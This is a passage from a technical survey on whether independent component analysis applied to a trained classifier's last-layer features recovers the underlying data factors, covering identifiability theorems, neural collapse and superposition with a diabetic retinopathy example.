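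The right side is a weighted sum of the squared sources. A softmax classifier's log-odds are a weighted sum of its last-layer features. If the classifier is perfect, the two sums are equal for every pair of segments. With enough segments and enough variety in loudness, the features must therefore be linear mixtures of $s_1^2, s_2^2$ and so on, however nonlinear the original mixing was. Linear ICA can then separate the squares, but it can't recover the signs of the sources.

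The sources are independent within each segment, but the ICA step also requires them to be independent across the whole data set, because it runs on all the segments together. Suppose both sources have variance 1 in one half of the segments and variance 9 in the other half. Their squares then have a correlation of 0.16 over the whole recording, because both sources tend to be larger in the high-variance half. *Neural-Kernelized Conditional Density Estimation* (2018), which extends the approach to other kinds of extra information, notes this requirement.

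### Linear agreement between trained networks

The same log-odds argument works for ordinary classifiers. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, compare two networks that give every input the same class probabilities. Let the networks have features $f$ and $f'$, and let $a_c$ and $a'_c$ be the rows of their readouts for class $c$. Dividing the probabilities of two classes cancels the softmax denominator, and taking logarithms gives

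$$(a_c - a_{c'})\cdot f(x) = (a'_c - a'_{c'})\cdot f'(x)$$

With $m$ features and $m$ linearly independent differences between classes, these equations give $f'(x) = R f(x)$ for some invertible matrix $R$. This is the converse of the change-of-basis argument, which showed that an invertible matrix leaves the predictions unchanged. With enough classes, no other change to the features does so. This requires at least $m+1$ classes. A language model with a large vocabulary has that many, but a network with 64 features would need at least 65 classes and has only five if it predicts five grades.

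The theorem compares two networks with each other and doesn't relate either one to the true factors. Two networks that both reduced an eye to a single severity number would also agree with each other. Connecting the features to the factors requires an assumption about how factors and labels are related.

### Whether labels cause factors or factors cause labels

In some data, the label is set before the factors. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) gives the example of handwritten digits, where a person thinks of a digit and then draws it. Theorems for this case usually assume that the factors, such as slant and stroke width, are independent among images with the same label. In other data, the label is assigned from the factors, as when an ophthalmologist grades an eye by its lesions.

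The direction matters for ICA because it affects whether one can expect the factors to be independent across all the data or only within each class. Ahuja and colleagues illustrate the label-first case with a label that is 0 or 1 with equal probability and factors that are Gaussian with variance 1 and a mean equal to the label. The factors are independent within each class. Over both classes together, any two of them have a correlation of 0.2, because both tend to be higher when the label is 1. ICA on the pooled data makes its components uncorrelated, so it cannot return these factors.

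If the class depends on the factors, the factors can be independent over the whole data set but dependent within a class. For example, among eyes graded severe, an eye with little bleeding probably has some other serious sign. This suits ICA, which is applied to the pooled data from all classes.

Retinopathy doesn't fit either case neatly. The ophthalmologist grades the lesions, but one disease causes all of them, so eyes with more bleeding probably tend to have more deposits. The factors would then be dependent in the pooled data even though they cause the label.

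### ERM-ICA

Ahuja and colleagues start from the factors. Their method, ERM-ICA, applies linear ICA after ordinary training by empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which minimises the average loss on the training examples. The method is essentially the procedure used in the retinopathy study, but supported by a theorem.

In the classification version, each image has $k$ separate yes-or-no labels instead of one grade. The $d$ factors in $z$ are independent and non-Gaussian. Label $j$ is "yes" with probability $\sigma(\gamma_j \cdot z)$, where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ and $\gamma_j$ is row $j$ of a matrix $\Gamma$. If there are as many labels and features as factors, and both $\Gamma$ and the readout $A$ are invertible, the theorem guarantees that ERM-ICA recovers every factor up to order and scale.

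The proof is short. A perfectly trained network gives the right probability for every label. Because $\sigma$ never takes the same value twice, the scores must match as well, so $A f(x) = \Gamma z$ and therefore

$$f(x) = A^{-1}\Gamma z$$

The features are now an invertible linear mixture of independent non-Gaussian sources, which is exactly the model that linear ICA can solve.

Recovering the factors up to a linear mixture depends mainly on the condition $k = d$. With a single label, training determines only the weighted sum $\gamma \cdot z$ and leaves the other $d - 1$ dimensions undetermined. Ahuja and colleagues prove a result for one label, but it applies to a different procedure, which forces the features to be independent during training, and it needs much stronger assumptions. For example, the rescaled factors must all have the same distribution, and the logarithm of its density must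 be a polynomial whose degree grows at least in proportion to $d$.

They tested the two-phase method on artificial data with 16, 24 and 50 factors. Each factor was a fair coin flip, which should be easy for ICA. An invertible two-layer network turned the factors into data, and a second small network learned to predict the labels from 5,000 examples. The number of labels was 50%, 75% or 100% of the number of factors.

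Ahuja and colleagues scored the result with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). They computed the absolute correlation between every recovered component and every true factor, then paired components with factors one to one so that the average correlation across pairs was as high as possible. That average is the MCC. An MCC of 1 means perfect recovery up to order and scale. They compared ICA with the raw features and with PCA.

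With numerical labels (regression), ICA recovered the factors clearly better than both alternatives at all three sizes. This held even with half as many labels as factors, a case the theorem doesn't cover. With yes-or-no labels, the gains were smaller, and ICA gave no advantage with 24 factors and 12 labels, or with 50 factors. The three methods predicted the labels about equally well, so good label predictions don't show that ICA has found the factors.

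Ahuja and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the trained classifier falling short of the best possible predictor. Their choice of labels may have contributed. They drew the entries of $\Gamma$ from a much wider distribution than in the regression experiments, because otherwise even a perfect classifier would often have been wrong. With such large weights, most labels are nearly certain, so they show which side of the boundary an example is on but little about its distance from the boundary, and the proof requires the exact score.

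### Reizinger and colleagues' theorem for ordinary classification

Most image classifiers predict one label from a list. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process*, prove a theorem for this setting, with the label first. The factors $z$ form a point on the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions. Each class $c$ has a direction $\mu_c$ on that sphere, and the images of the class scatter around it with density

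$$p(z \mid c) \propto e^{\tau\, \mu_c \cdot z}$$

This is the von Mises–Fisher distribution, the spherical counterpart of an isotropic Gaussian. A larger $\tau$ means that a class is more tightly concentrated around its direction. The classes are equally common, the image is a continuous one-to-one function of $z$, and the network has $d$ features. The differences between class directions must also span all $d$ dimensions, which takes at least $d+1$ classes.

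Under these assumptions, any network that globally minimizes the cross-entropy (logarithmic) loss has features that are exactly linear in $z$. By Bayes' rule, the true log-odds between two classes are $\tau(\mu_c - \mu_{c'})\cdot z$, and the network can match them for all pairs of classes only if its features are linear in $z$. Reizinger and colleagues first prove this for a task in which every training picture is its own class. They conclude that the labels can be almost arbitrary, provided the data follow the model.

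They checked the theorem on simulated data with known factors. The score is $R^2$, the percentage of the variance in the true factors that a linear function of the features predicts on new examples.

| Dimensions $d$ | Classes | Concentration $\tau$ | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 10 | 99.8 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 97.2 |
| 20 | 100 | 10 | 82.1 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 97.5 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 10 | 99.8 |
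| 5 | 100 | 5 | 99.7 |
| 5 | 100 | 50 | 65.5 |

Recovery is almost perfect in five dimensions and noticeably worse in twenty, even though all of these settings satisfy the theorem's assumptions about the data. The fall in $R^2$ to 65.5 for tight classes is more worrying for real classifiers, because their classes are often well separated. Images in a tight class differ little from one another, so they may contain too little information about how the scores should vary within the class. When the data violated the assumption about their distribution, $R^2$ was 99.6 with Gaussian scatter around the class directions and 85.4 with Laplace scatter, which has heavier tails.

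### A sphere has no preferred axes

Even a perfect $R^2$ would not justify running ICA here. In Reizinger and colleagues' model, the factors pooled across all classes are uniformly distributed on the sphere. Rotating this distribution leaves it unchanged, so it has no axes for ICA to find. Its coordinates aren't independent either, because their squares must add up to 1.

This case is easier to misread than the Gaussian one. For a point drawn uniformly from a sphere in $d$ dimensions, each coordinate has excess kurtosis $-6/(d+2)$, or about $-0.86$ for $d = 5$. An analyst would see clearly non-Gaussian components and might take them for real sources, but every other direction has the same kurtosis. With a finite number of classes, the pooled distribution is only approximately uniform, and any preferred directions come from the placement of the classes.

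The theorem therefore supports the claim that training leaves a linear mixture of the factors, but not that ICA can then separate them. Anyone using ICA also has to assume that the factors are independent and non-Gaussian, as Ahuja and colleagues do.

### Decoding known factors from trained networks

Reizinger and colleagues also looked for linear factors in networks trained on pictures, some of which came from collections with known factors, mostly computer-generated. They trained a convolutional network with 512 features to predict the object's category, then used linear functions of the features to predict other factors. On *Shapes 3D*, the correlation between predicted and true object size was 0.99, compared with 0.21 when they predicted it directly from the pixels. On photographs of a real robot arm's workspace, the corresponding values for horizontal position were 0.83 and 0.14. They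 left out periodic factors such as orientation, which follow a circle rather than a straight axis.

For natural photographs, the team used ImageNet-X, in which people labeled how ImageNet pictures differ from the usual, such as by being unusually dark. They took two networks trained on ImageNet, a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features and a vision transformer with 768, and fitted a linear classifier for each of 17 factors. They balanced the examples so that guessing would be right half the time. In most cases, the trained networks' features gave accuracy significantly above 50%, after a correction for the number of tests. Brightness and darkness were also readable from untrained networks or raw pixels, so the results for those two factors reveal little about the effect of training.

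These experiments show that a linear classifier can find many factors in the features, but not that the features are a linear mixture of those factors alone, which ICA requires. The classifier can find an annotated factor because it is fitted with the annotations, whereas ICA has to find the factor's direction without them. Reizinger and colleagues also acknowledge that the ImageNet-X factors are probably not the true ones behind the pictures.

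### What the readout leaves undetermined

Real networks often have more features than the task needs. Zhou and Klindt prove a theorem that allows for this and covers both causal directions. They assume that the image is a continuous, invertible function of $d$ factors $z$ and that the true class probabilities are $\text{softmax}(\Gamma z)$, where $\Gamma$ has one row $\gamma_c$ per class. Only differences between rows affect these probabilities, and the number of dimensions these differences span is the effective dimension $d'$. It can't exceed $d$ or the number of classes minus one.

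Write $h(z)$ for the last-layer features as a function of the factors. If the network has $m \geq d'$ features, then at every global minimum of the cross-entropy loss

$$h(z) = Mz + v(z), \qquad AM = \Gamma, \qquad A\,v(z) = 0$$

(Zhou and Klindt call the mixing matrix $A$ rather than $M$.) The part $Mz$ is linear in the factors. The part $v(z)$ has no effect on the scores, so the loss doesn't constrain it, and it can be any continuous function of the factors.

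The proof has three steps.

1. The cross-entropy loss is the unavoidable uncertainty of the labels plus a penalty that is zero only when the predicted probabilities are right. With $m \geq d'$ a network can bring the penalty to zero, so every global minimum has the right probabilities.
2. Equal probabilities mean equal log-odds, so $(a_c - a_{c'})\cdot h(z) = (\gamma_c - \gamma_{c'})\cdot z$ for every pair of classes.
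3. Choose a largest possible set of linearly independent readout differences and stack them as the rows of a matrix $C$, with the matching rows of factor weights in $B$. Then $C\,h(z) = Bz$. The part of $h(z)$ in the span of the rows of $C$ must be $C^T(CC^T)^{-1}Bz$, which is $Mz$. Whatever is perpendicular to those rows is $v(z)$.

Suppose two classes, mild and severe, have true log-odds $2z_1 + z_2$, and a network with two features uses the first as its log-odds. The first feature must then equal $2z_1 + z_2$ to minimize the loss. The second can be $z_1$, $z_1 z_2$, or zero everywhere without changing the loss.

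The readout differences span the classifier-visible subspace, the directions in feature space that can change the differences between class scores. The theorem guarantees linearity only in this subspace. Running ICA on all the features mixes the guaranteed part with $v(z)$, so the theorem supports ICA only if one first projects the features onto the visible subspace. For five grades, that subspace has at most four dimensions. Recovering the factors also requires as many visible dimensions as factors. In the example, the only visible quantity is $2z_1 + z_2$, and no linear method can recover both $z_1$ and $z_2$ from it.

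When the factors are drawn first, the theorem holds whatever their distribution. If they are independent, at most one is Gaussian, and $d' = d$, then the projected features are an invertible linear mixture of the factors, and linear ICA recovers the factors. Together, the theorem and linear ICA provide the strongest theoretical case for the procedure. They extend the guarantee of ERM-ICA to ordinary single-label classification and to networks with surplus features.

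The unconstrained part $v(z)$ can still contain useful information. *dSprites*, one of the artificial datasets that Reizinger and colleagues used, has only three shapes, so the visible subspace has at most two dimensions. Yet their linear functions predicted scale and both coordinates of position from the 512 features with correlations of 0.92 to 0.99. Two dimensions can't hold three unrelated factors that well, so much of this information must lie outside the visible subspace. The theorem doesn't explain why it is there, but the structure of convolutional networks may.

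### Too few features

The guarantee no longer holds if the network has fewer features than the effective dimension. Zhou and Klindt prove that the best features are then generically nonlinear, meaning that exceptions require coincidences in $\Gamma$. A linear map to fewer dimensions sends some different factor values to the same features, and they show that a network can reduce its loss by making the map nonlinear.

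They tested this with an effective dimension of 8, 64 classes and between 2 and 10 features. With fewer than 8 features, a nonlinear network matched the true probabilities better than a linear one for all three distributions of factors they tried. With 8 or more, both networks matched the probabilities almost perfectly.

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the effective dimension is at most 999. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, which is enough, but the loss leaves over a thousand dimensions unconstrained. The vision transformer has 768 features, which could be too few.

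### Two ways to single factors without ICA

Zhou and Klindt go on to ask when one can recover individual factors. Neither of their answers uses ICA.

In the first, the label comes before the factors, which are non-negative and, within each class, independent and exponentially distributed. There are as many features as factors, and the features are also non-negative. Zhou and Klindt hold the features' total within-class variance fixed and, among the networks that minimise the loss, take the one with the lowest energy, which is the average sum of squared features. They prove that each of its features follows exactly one factor.

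This is because mixing positive quantities increases the energy. If two independent factors each have mean 1 and variance 1, using them directly as features gives an energy of 4, because each has an average square of 2. The features $0.8z_1 + 0.6z_2$ and $0.6z_1 + 0.8z_2$ also each have variance 1, but their means are 1.4, so their energy is $2(1 + 1.96) = 5.92$.

In simulations with five factors and 100 classes, training often approached this solution slowly. Without weight decay, a penalty on large weights that also tends to keep activations small, only 3 of 10 runs reached an MCC of 0.90 within a million updates. With a weight decay of 0.03, all 10 did. The result also held when some assumptions were violated. For example, with weight decay, the MCC was still 0.968 when features could be negative. But when Zhou and Klindt flipped the sign of each factor with probability 0.1, the MCC fell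 from 0.994 to 0.770, and at probability 0.5 it fell to 0.049. The result therefore requires factors that are amounts, such as the area of bleeding, rather than factors that vary in both directions, such as position.

The second answer starts from the factors and allows more of them than there are visible dimensions. It assumes that the factors are sparse, with at most $r$ nonzero in any image, and that no nonzero combination of $2r$ or fewer factors is invisible to the labels. If two different sparse factor vectors gave the same visible features, their difference would be such an invisible combination, so each visible feature vector corresponds to only one sparse factor vector. Methods that look for sparse solutions, including sparse autoencoders, may then find it.

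Zhou and Klindt tested this with 16 factors and 8 features. A sparse method given the true mixing matrix or factors recovered the factors almost perfectly, while an ordinary linear fit explained only about half of their variance, as expected from 8 linear measurements of 16 factors. Linear ICA has the same limit. A sparse method that had to estimate the directions reached an MCC of about 0.86 when one factor was active at a time, and did notably worse with two or three.

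They also looked for indirect evidence in networks trained on photographs, where the true factors are unknown. If individual features had recovered real factors, the easily interpretable ones should have close matches in other networks. In all 12 comparisons between four vision models, features with higher interpretability scores tended to correlate more strongly with some feature of the other network. This fits the theory, but two networks could also share a feature for other reasons, such as being trained on the same photographs.

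### The assumptions that real classifiers break

For any data, a perfect classifier's visible features are a linear function of the true log-odds between the classes. But the claim that these log-odds are linear in the factors follows entirely from the proofs' assumptions.

The retinopathy grades violate this assumption. Under the definitions used in the 2018 study, an eye with 20 haemorrhages in each quadrant and no beaded veins is grade 3, and so is an eye with beaded veins in two quadrants and no haemorrhages. An eye halfway between them, with 10 haemorrhages per quadrant and beading in one, meets neither criterion and is grade 2 if it has no other severe signs. Scores that are linear in the lesion amounts can't reproduce these grades, because if grade 3 outscores grade 2 for the first two eyes, it also does for the eye halfway between them.

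That study also used a different loss. All the theorems require the network to match the true probabilities, which the cross-entropy loss encourages. The retinopathy team instead minimised $\log(1-\kappa)$, where $1-\kappa$ is a ratio of two sums, each linear in the network's probabilities. Such a ratio always has a minimum at which every eye gets a single grade with probability 1. Training on this loss therefore doesn't push the network to reproduce the true odds, so the log-odds step fails at the start.

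Invertibility is also doubtful, because a photograph doesn't always determine the factors. A haemorrhage can hide a deposit behind it, and poor focus can erase small lesions. Reizinger and colleagues' theorem also assumes equal class sizes, but this is less of a problem. Zhou and Klindt point out that unequal sizes only add a constant to each class's score, which a readout with adjustable constants can absorb.

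Small errors in the features would be tolerable if they were Gaussian noise independent of the sources. Forré (2026) proves in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* that the data still determine the mixing matrix under such noise, up to the order and scale of its columns, even if the noise is correlated across features. The proof requires that the sources contain no independent Gaussian part and that the columns of the mixing matrix be linearly independent. But a classifier's errors are unlikely to be this kind of noise, because they depend on the image.

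Ordinary training with cross-entropy introduces one such error. The theorems describe a network that minimises the loss over the whole population of images, while a real network is trained on a finite set with one definite label per image. Once it classifies all of those images correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by making its scores larger, which pushes the predicted probabilities towards 0 and 1 even where the true label is uncertain. Continued training can move the features away from the linear mixture that ICA requires and towards an arrangement that mainly separates the classes.

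## The view that the classes dominate what ICA finds

Features that mainly separate the classes form clusters, and their distribution along a direction from one cluster to another is usually lumpy and non-Gaussian. ICA searches for non-Gaussian directions, so it may recover the class labels instead of the factors behind them. For example, a component that separates sick eyes from healthy ones may only reproduce the ophthalmologists' labels.

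### Two factors and one label

In the label-first example from Ahuja and colleagues, ICA can't return the factors, because they have a correlation of 0.2 across the whole data set. With two factors, it is easy to work out what ICA returns instead. Write the factors as

$$Z_1 = Y + n_1, \qquad Z_2 = Y + n_2$$

where the label $Y$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. Now take the sum and the difference:

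$$u = \frac{Z_1 + Z_2}{\sqrt2} = \sqrt2\,Y + \frac{n_1+n_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad v = \frac{Z_1 - Z_2}{\sqrt2} = \frac{n_1 - n_2}{\sqrt2}$$

The label cancels out of $v$, which leaves only Gaussian noise. The noise in $u$ is independent of the noise in $v$, so $u$ and $v$ are independent. The ICA model therefore holds exactly with $u$ and $v$ as the sources, and ICA recovers them because only one is Gaussian. All the non-Gaussian shape comes from $u$, the axis that separates the classes. The excess kurtosis is $-0.22$ along $u$, $-0.08$ along either factor and 0 along $v$.

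A test of independence wouldn't reveal the problem, because the components are independent. Comparing them with a known factor could mislead too. The class axis $u$ has a correlation of 0.77 with each factor, so someone who had measured only the bleeding in each eye might well label it "bleeding".

The effect grows with the number of factors. If $d$ factors all follow the label in this way, the excess kurtosis along their sum is $-2\left(\frac{d}{d+4}\right)^2$, which is $-1.02$ for ten factors. The other $d-1$ directions are Gaussian, so ICA returns one class axis and arbitrary axes for the rest.

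### Neural collapse

The classes overlap heavily in the example, but training can push them much further apart. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 networks of three standard designs on seven image collections, from handwritten digits to ImageNet. They kept training after the networks classified almost every training image correctly, and observed four changes in the last layer that they together call neural collapse.

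1. The features of the training images in each class converge on the class mean.
2. The class means move to equal distances from their common centre and to equal angles from one another, as far apart as possible. They form a regular simplex, which is a triangle for three classes and a tetrahedron for four. With $C$ classes, the cosine of each angle is $-1/(C-1)$, so five classes lie about 104 degrees apart.
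3. Each class's row of the readout points in the same direction as the class mean.
4. The network chooses the class whose mean is nearest to the image's features.

Papyan and colleagues measure the first change by comparing the covariance within classes, $\Sigma_W$, with the covariance between class means, $\Sigma_B$. Their measure is $\text{tr}(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^\dagger)/C$, where the dagger marks a generalised inverse. It is zero when every image lies at its class mean.

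Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, give a theoretical reason for the pattern. They replace everything below the readout with free variables, so each training image can have any feature vector, subject to a limit on the vectors' average size. They prove that when the classes are equally common, every optimal solution has the collapsed form. The images play no part in this model, so the solution would be the same if the labels were random.

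Under full collapse, the features of the training images would take only $C$ different values. A mild case and a serious case with the same grade would have identical features, so no method could use them to recover factors that vary within a grade, such as the amount of bleeding.

### How far real networks collapse

Small networks can come close to full collapse. In *Topological Neural Collapse*, Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026) trained networks with six hidden layers for 300 passes through the data. The measure of within-class variation fell from 1.25 to 0.004 on handwritten digits (MNIST) and from 21.3 to 0.034 on small photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10). By the end, between 24% and 56% of the units in the last hidden layer output zero for every training image of a typical class. Most of these units still responded to other classes, so a single unit's output could give some information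 about the label.

Collapse has not been found on some larger and harder tasks. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization*, report that on ImageNet it "does not materialize". The spread within classes remains substantial, and it is larger for classes that the network classifies less accurately. Accuracy varies widely between classes, from 100% on a ResNet-50's best class to 16% on its worst. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, looked for collapse in a ResNet-50 trained further on photographs of birds and of celebrities, and in a language model trained on two text collections. They found that it either didn't happen or would take longer than the usual length of training. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) describes collapse as well documented but not enforced by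 standard training.

The choice of images also matters. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows a ResNet-18 whose features collapse on the CIFAR-10 training images but not on the test images. Other researchers have found that collapse carries over to new images, so the question isn't settled. Running ICA on images the network never trained on is still an easy precaution, though the retinopathy team ran it on the training set.

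Their network probably didn't collapse fully. It is small, it trained on altered copies of the photographs, and expert graders disagree about many eyes, so it is unlikely to have fitted every training label. The scores that de la Torre and colleagues print for one grade-3 eye are more direct evidence. For grades 0 to 4, they are $-661.0$, $-294.1$, $-10.3$, 70.3 and 26.3. Full collapse onto a regular simplex would give the four wrong grades equal scores. Instead, the scores fall steadily with distance from grade 3, as one would expect from a loss that penalises distant errors more.

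### Ordered grades and rare classes

Collapse takes a different form when the classes have an order. *Neural Collapse in Cumulative Link Models for Ordinal Regression* (2025) studies networks that compute a single number and compare it with a series of thresholds, a standard way to predict ordered categories. In the idealised model with fixed thresholds, the features collapse to their class means, which lie on one line in the order of the classes. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) also finds collapse in networks that predict numerical quantities. The retinopathy network has a separate score for each grade and a different loss, so the proof for ordered classes doesn't cover it. Still, its scores for that one eye look more like positions on a line than corners of a simplex.

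The class means can also take other shapes, but whitening removes the differences before they can affect ICA. Massion, Makhlouf and Massart (2026), in *The role of class encoding in neural collapse*, prove for an idealised model that a stronger penalty on the readout's constants turns the simplex of class means into a set of perpendicular vectors. Hong and Ling (2024), in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, find that when some classes are more common than others, the features still collapse to their class means but the means no longer form a regular simplex. As long as the $C$ class means span $C-1$ dimensions, whitening moves them to positions that depend only on how common each class is, apart from a rotation.

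Losing dimensions does matter. If the means lie on a line, ICA can return only one component, overall severity. Very rare classes can also lose a dimension, which Fang and colleagues call minority collapse. Once the common classes outnumber the rare ones by a certain factor, the readout gives all the rare classes the same weights, so the network can no longer distinguish them. They predicted this from their model and then observed it in networks trained on CIFAR-10 with fewer images in three of the ten classes. In the retinopathy data, healthy eyes outnumber grade-4 eyes by 35 to 1, but the team balanced the grades during training, which should counteract minority collapse.

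### The class directions that ICA favours

Suppose that the features have collapsed fully and the class means span $C-1$ dimensions. Every component then takes one value per class. The simplest component separates one class, which makes up a share $p$ of the images, from all the others. Scaled to mean zero and variance one, it equals $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ for that class and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ for the rest, and its excess kurtosis is

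$$\frac{1 - 6p(1-p)}{p(1-p)} = \frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 6$$

With equally common classes, the excess kurtosis is 0.25 for 5 classes, 5.1 for 10 and about 995 for 1,000. For comparison, the Laplace distribution, a common model for heavy tails, has one of 3. With 1,000 collapsed classes, an ICA based on kurtosis would therefore return components that each pick out roughly one class.

With five equally common classes, ICA would find a component that separates two classes from the other three. Such a component has $p = 0.4$ and an excess kurtosis of $-1.83$. Because ICA ignores the sign, this is a much stronger signal than the 0.25 for a single class. All ten ways to choose the two classes give the same kurtosis, so the random starting point decides which one a one-at-a-time search finds first. The pairing is therefore not evidence that the two classes have anything in common. Single classes give the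 stronger signal only when there are at least seven equally common classes.

The grades in the retinopathy data differ greatly in frequency. The table shows the formula's values for the original training photographs, without the extra copies. The last column gives the difference from a Gaussian on the $\log\cosh$ contrast.

| Grade | Share of training photographs | Excess kurtosis of "this grade or not" | $\log\cosh$ difference |
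|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.8% | −0.8 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 7.0% | 9.5 | −0.13 |
| 2 | 14.8% | 1.9 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 2.4% | 36.9 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 2.1% | 42.4 | −0.23 |

Kurtosis strongly favours the rarest grades, because extreme values dominate it. Using $\log\cosh$ gives the same ranking but favours them less. Grade 4 has 22 times the kurtosis of grade 2 but only about 5 times the $\log\cosh$ difference. As a class becomes rarer, its kurtosis grows without limit, while the $\log\cosh$ difference levels off at about $-0.37$. The contrast $-e^{-u^2/2}$ also levels off. The choice of contrast function can therefore change which classes show up first, even with the same features.

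These components would not be independent of each other, even though ICA returned them, because an image that belongs to one class can't belong to another. A component that picks out grade 4 therefore always carries some information about a component that picks out grade 3.

De la Torre and colleagues' description of their components partly fits the objection. They conclude from the plot of the new classifier's weights that the components differentiate between grades 0, 2 and 4. One would expect this if the components were class directions, but also if they measured real lesion amounts, since the grades depend on the lesions.

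### What survives within a class

The best reply to the objection is that features can look collapsed and still contain detail that the labels don't. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten CIFAR-10 categories into five pairs, such as "airplane or dog", and trained a ResNet-18 on the merged labels. The standard measures showed neural collapse into five clusters. But when they plotted each cluster separately with t-SNE, it split into two groups that matched the original categories.

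To measure how much information had survived, they divided each cluster in two automatically, without using the original labels, and trained a linear classifier on the ten groups. It reached 93% accuracy on the original ten-category test, about the same as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. The groups were still visible after 1,000 passes through the data. The effect also appeared in DenseNet, another common design, but not in VGG, an older one.

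The merged categories had little in common, which made them easier to separate. In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues used the 20 official groups of CIFAR-100, each containing five related categories. The network kept buses, trains and pickup trucks apart from bicycles and motorcycles, but mixed bicycles with motorcycles and crabs with lobsters. Two kinds of retinal lesion that lead to the same grade may be more like these related categories.

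Hill and colleagues' work on bird photographs suggests the same. The labels distinguish land birds from water birds, and the background usually matches the bird. Retraining only the readout can make a network trained on these photographs rely less on the background, so the features must contain information about the bird and the background that a new readout can weight differently.

Yang and colleagues used t-SNE, which is nonlinear, on one class at a time, and they knew that each class contained two groups. ICA has to find the same structure with a single linear map for all classes. The remaining variation is small, but that alone doesn't prevent ICA from finding it, because whitening scales every direction to variance one. This works only if the analyst keeps the low-variance directions, and whitening also amplifies any noise in them.

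One direction separates airplanes from dogs within their merged class. Airplanes have one value along it, dogs have the opposite value, and the other 80% of images are at zero. The excess kurtosis is $1/0.2 - 3 = 2$, however small the gap between airplanes and dogs. That slightly exceeds the 1.83 for the best split of the five classes, so ICA could find this direction. But noise quickly reduces the excess kurtosis, which drops to 0.4 if all images also scatter along this direction with a standard deviation of a quarter of the gap.

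Such a component would describe a contrast inside one class and would be close to zero for everything else. By contrast, ICA can recover an amount of bleeding that varies across all grades only if its direction is roughly the same in every grade. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto provide some evidence against such a common structure. In their collapsed networks, the pattern of correlations between units differed from class to class, even after they excluded most of the units that had gone silent for whole classes. But the pattern also differed between random halves of the same class. On MNIST, this difference was 72% as large as the difference between classes, so much of the remaining difference between classes may have been unstable.

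Whether ICA finds shared factors or classes depends on how far apart the classes are and on the shape of the variation within them. Suppose the noise in the two-factor example has a Laplace distribution with the same variance as the Gaussian one. An ICA that maximises the total squared kurtosis then returns two components that each correlate at 0.995 with one of the factors. The match isn't perfect because ICA makes its components uncorrelated and the factors have a correlation of 0.2. If the class means are two standard deviations apart instead of one in each factor, the same ICA returns the sum and the difference, as it did with Gaussian noise.

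One remedy is to subtract its class mean from each feature vector and run ICA on what is left. In the Laplace example, this recovers both factors exactly, however far apart the classes are. In the Gaussian example, only Gaussian noise is left, so ICA has no basis for choosing axes. The remedy relies on the factors being independent within each class. They may not be when they determine the label, as lesions determine a retinopathy grade, and subtracting the means doesn't remove that dependence.

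## The view that features are sparse and outnumber the dimensions

Subtracting the class means doesn't help if the last layer holds more factors than it has dimensions. The basic ICA model has as many sources as observed variables, so ICA on 64 last-layer features returns at most 64 components. Many researchers who study the internal workings of neural networks think that a layer can store far more properties of its input than that, as long as each property is present in few inputs. (They call these properties features. In the ICA model they correspond to the latent factors.)

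### Three factors in two dimensions

Suppose that a layer has only two numbers and stores three factors: bleeding, fatty deposits and new blood vessels. Each factor is present in 5% of images, independently of the others. The layer gives each factor a direction, with the three directions 120 degrees apart:

$$f = s_1 d_1 + s_2 d_2 + s_3 d_3, \qquad d_1 = (1, 0),\quad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\quad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

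Here $s_i$ is 1 if factor $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent.

No weighted sum of the two numbers depends on bleeding alone. For deposits and new vessels to have no effect on the sum, its weights would have to be perpendicular to both $d_2$ and $d_3$, and the only such vector in the plane is zero. Every ICA component is a weighted sum of the two numbers, so no choice of axes can give a component that depends only on bleeding.

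ICA also has little to guide its choice of axes. The variance is the same in every direction, so whitening changes only the scale. A single factor has an excess kurtosis of 15.1, and every direction in the plane has exactly half of that, because the fourth powers of the cosines of its angles to $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ add up to 9/8. An ICA based on kurtosis therefore cannot distinguish between axes. The $\log\cosh$ contrast can, but it favours directions perpendicular to one of the factors, such as the vertical axis, which measures deposits minus new vessels.

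A simple nonlinear step works much better. It takes the dot product of $f$ with each of the three directions and replaces negative results with zero.

| Factors present | The two numbers in $f$ | Result for bleeding, deposits, new vessels |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeding | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Deposits | −0.5, 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
| New vessels | −0.5, −0.87 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Bleeding and deposits | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
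| All three | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The step is exact when one factor is present but inaccurate when several are. If each factor appears in 5% of images, only about one in twenty of the images with any factor have more than one. If each factor appeared in half of the images, half of all images would have at least two, and the arrangement would be nearly useless.

### Superposition

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) use "superposition" to mean storing more features than there are dimensions. They trained small networks to compress a list of artificial factors into fewer numbers and then rebuild the list, with a ReLU at the end. In one experiment, the networks had two dimensions for five factors of unequal importance. When the factors were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each factor was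 absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. For three equally important and equally sparse factors, the best arrangement is the triangle in the example above.

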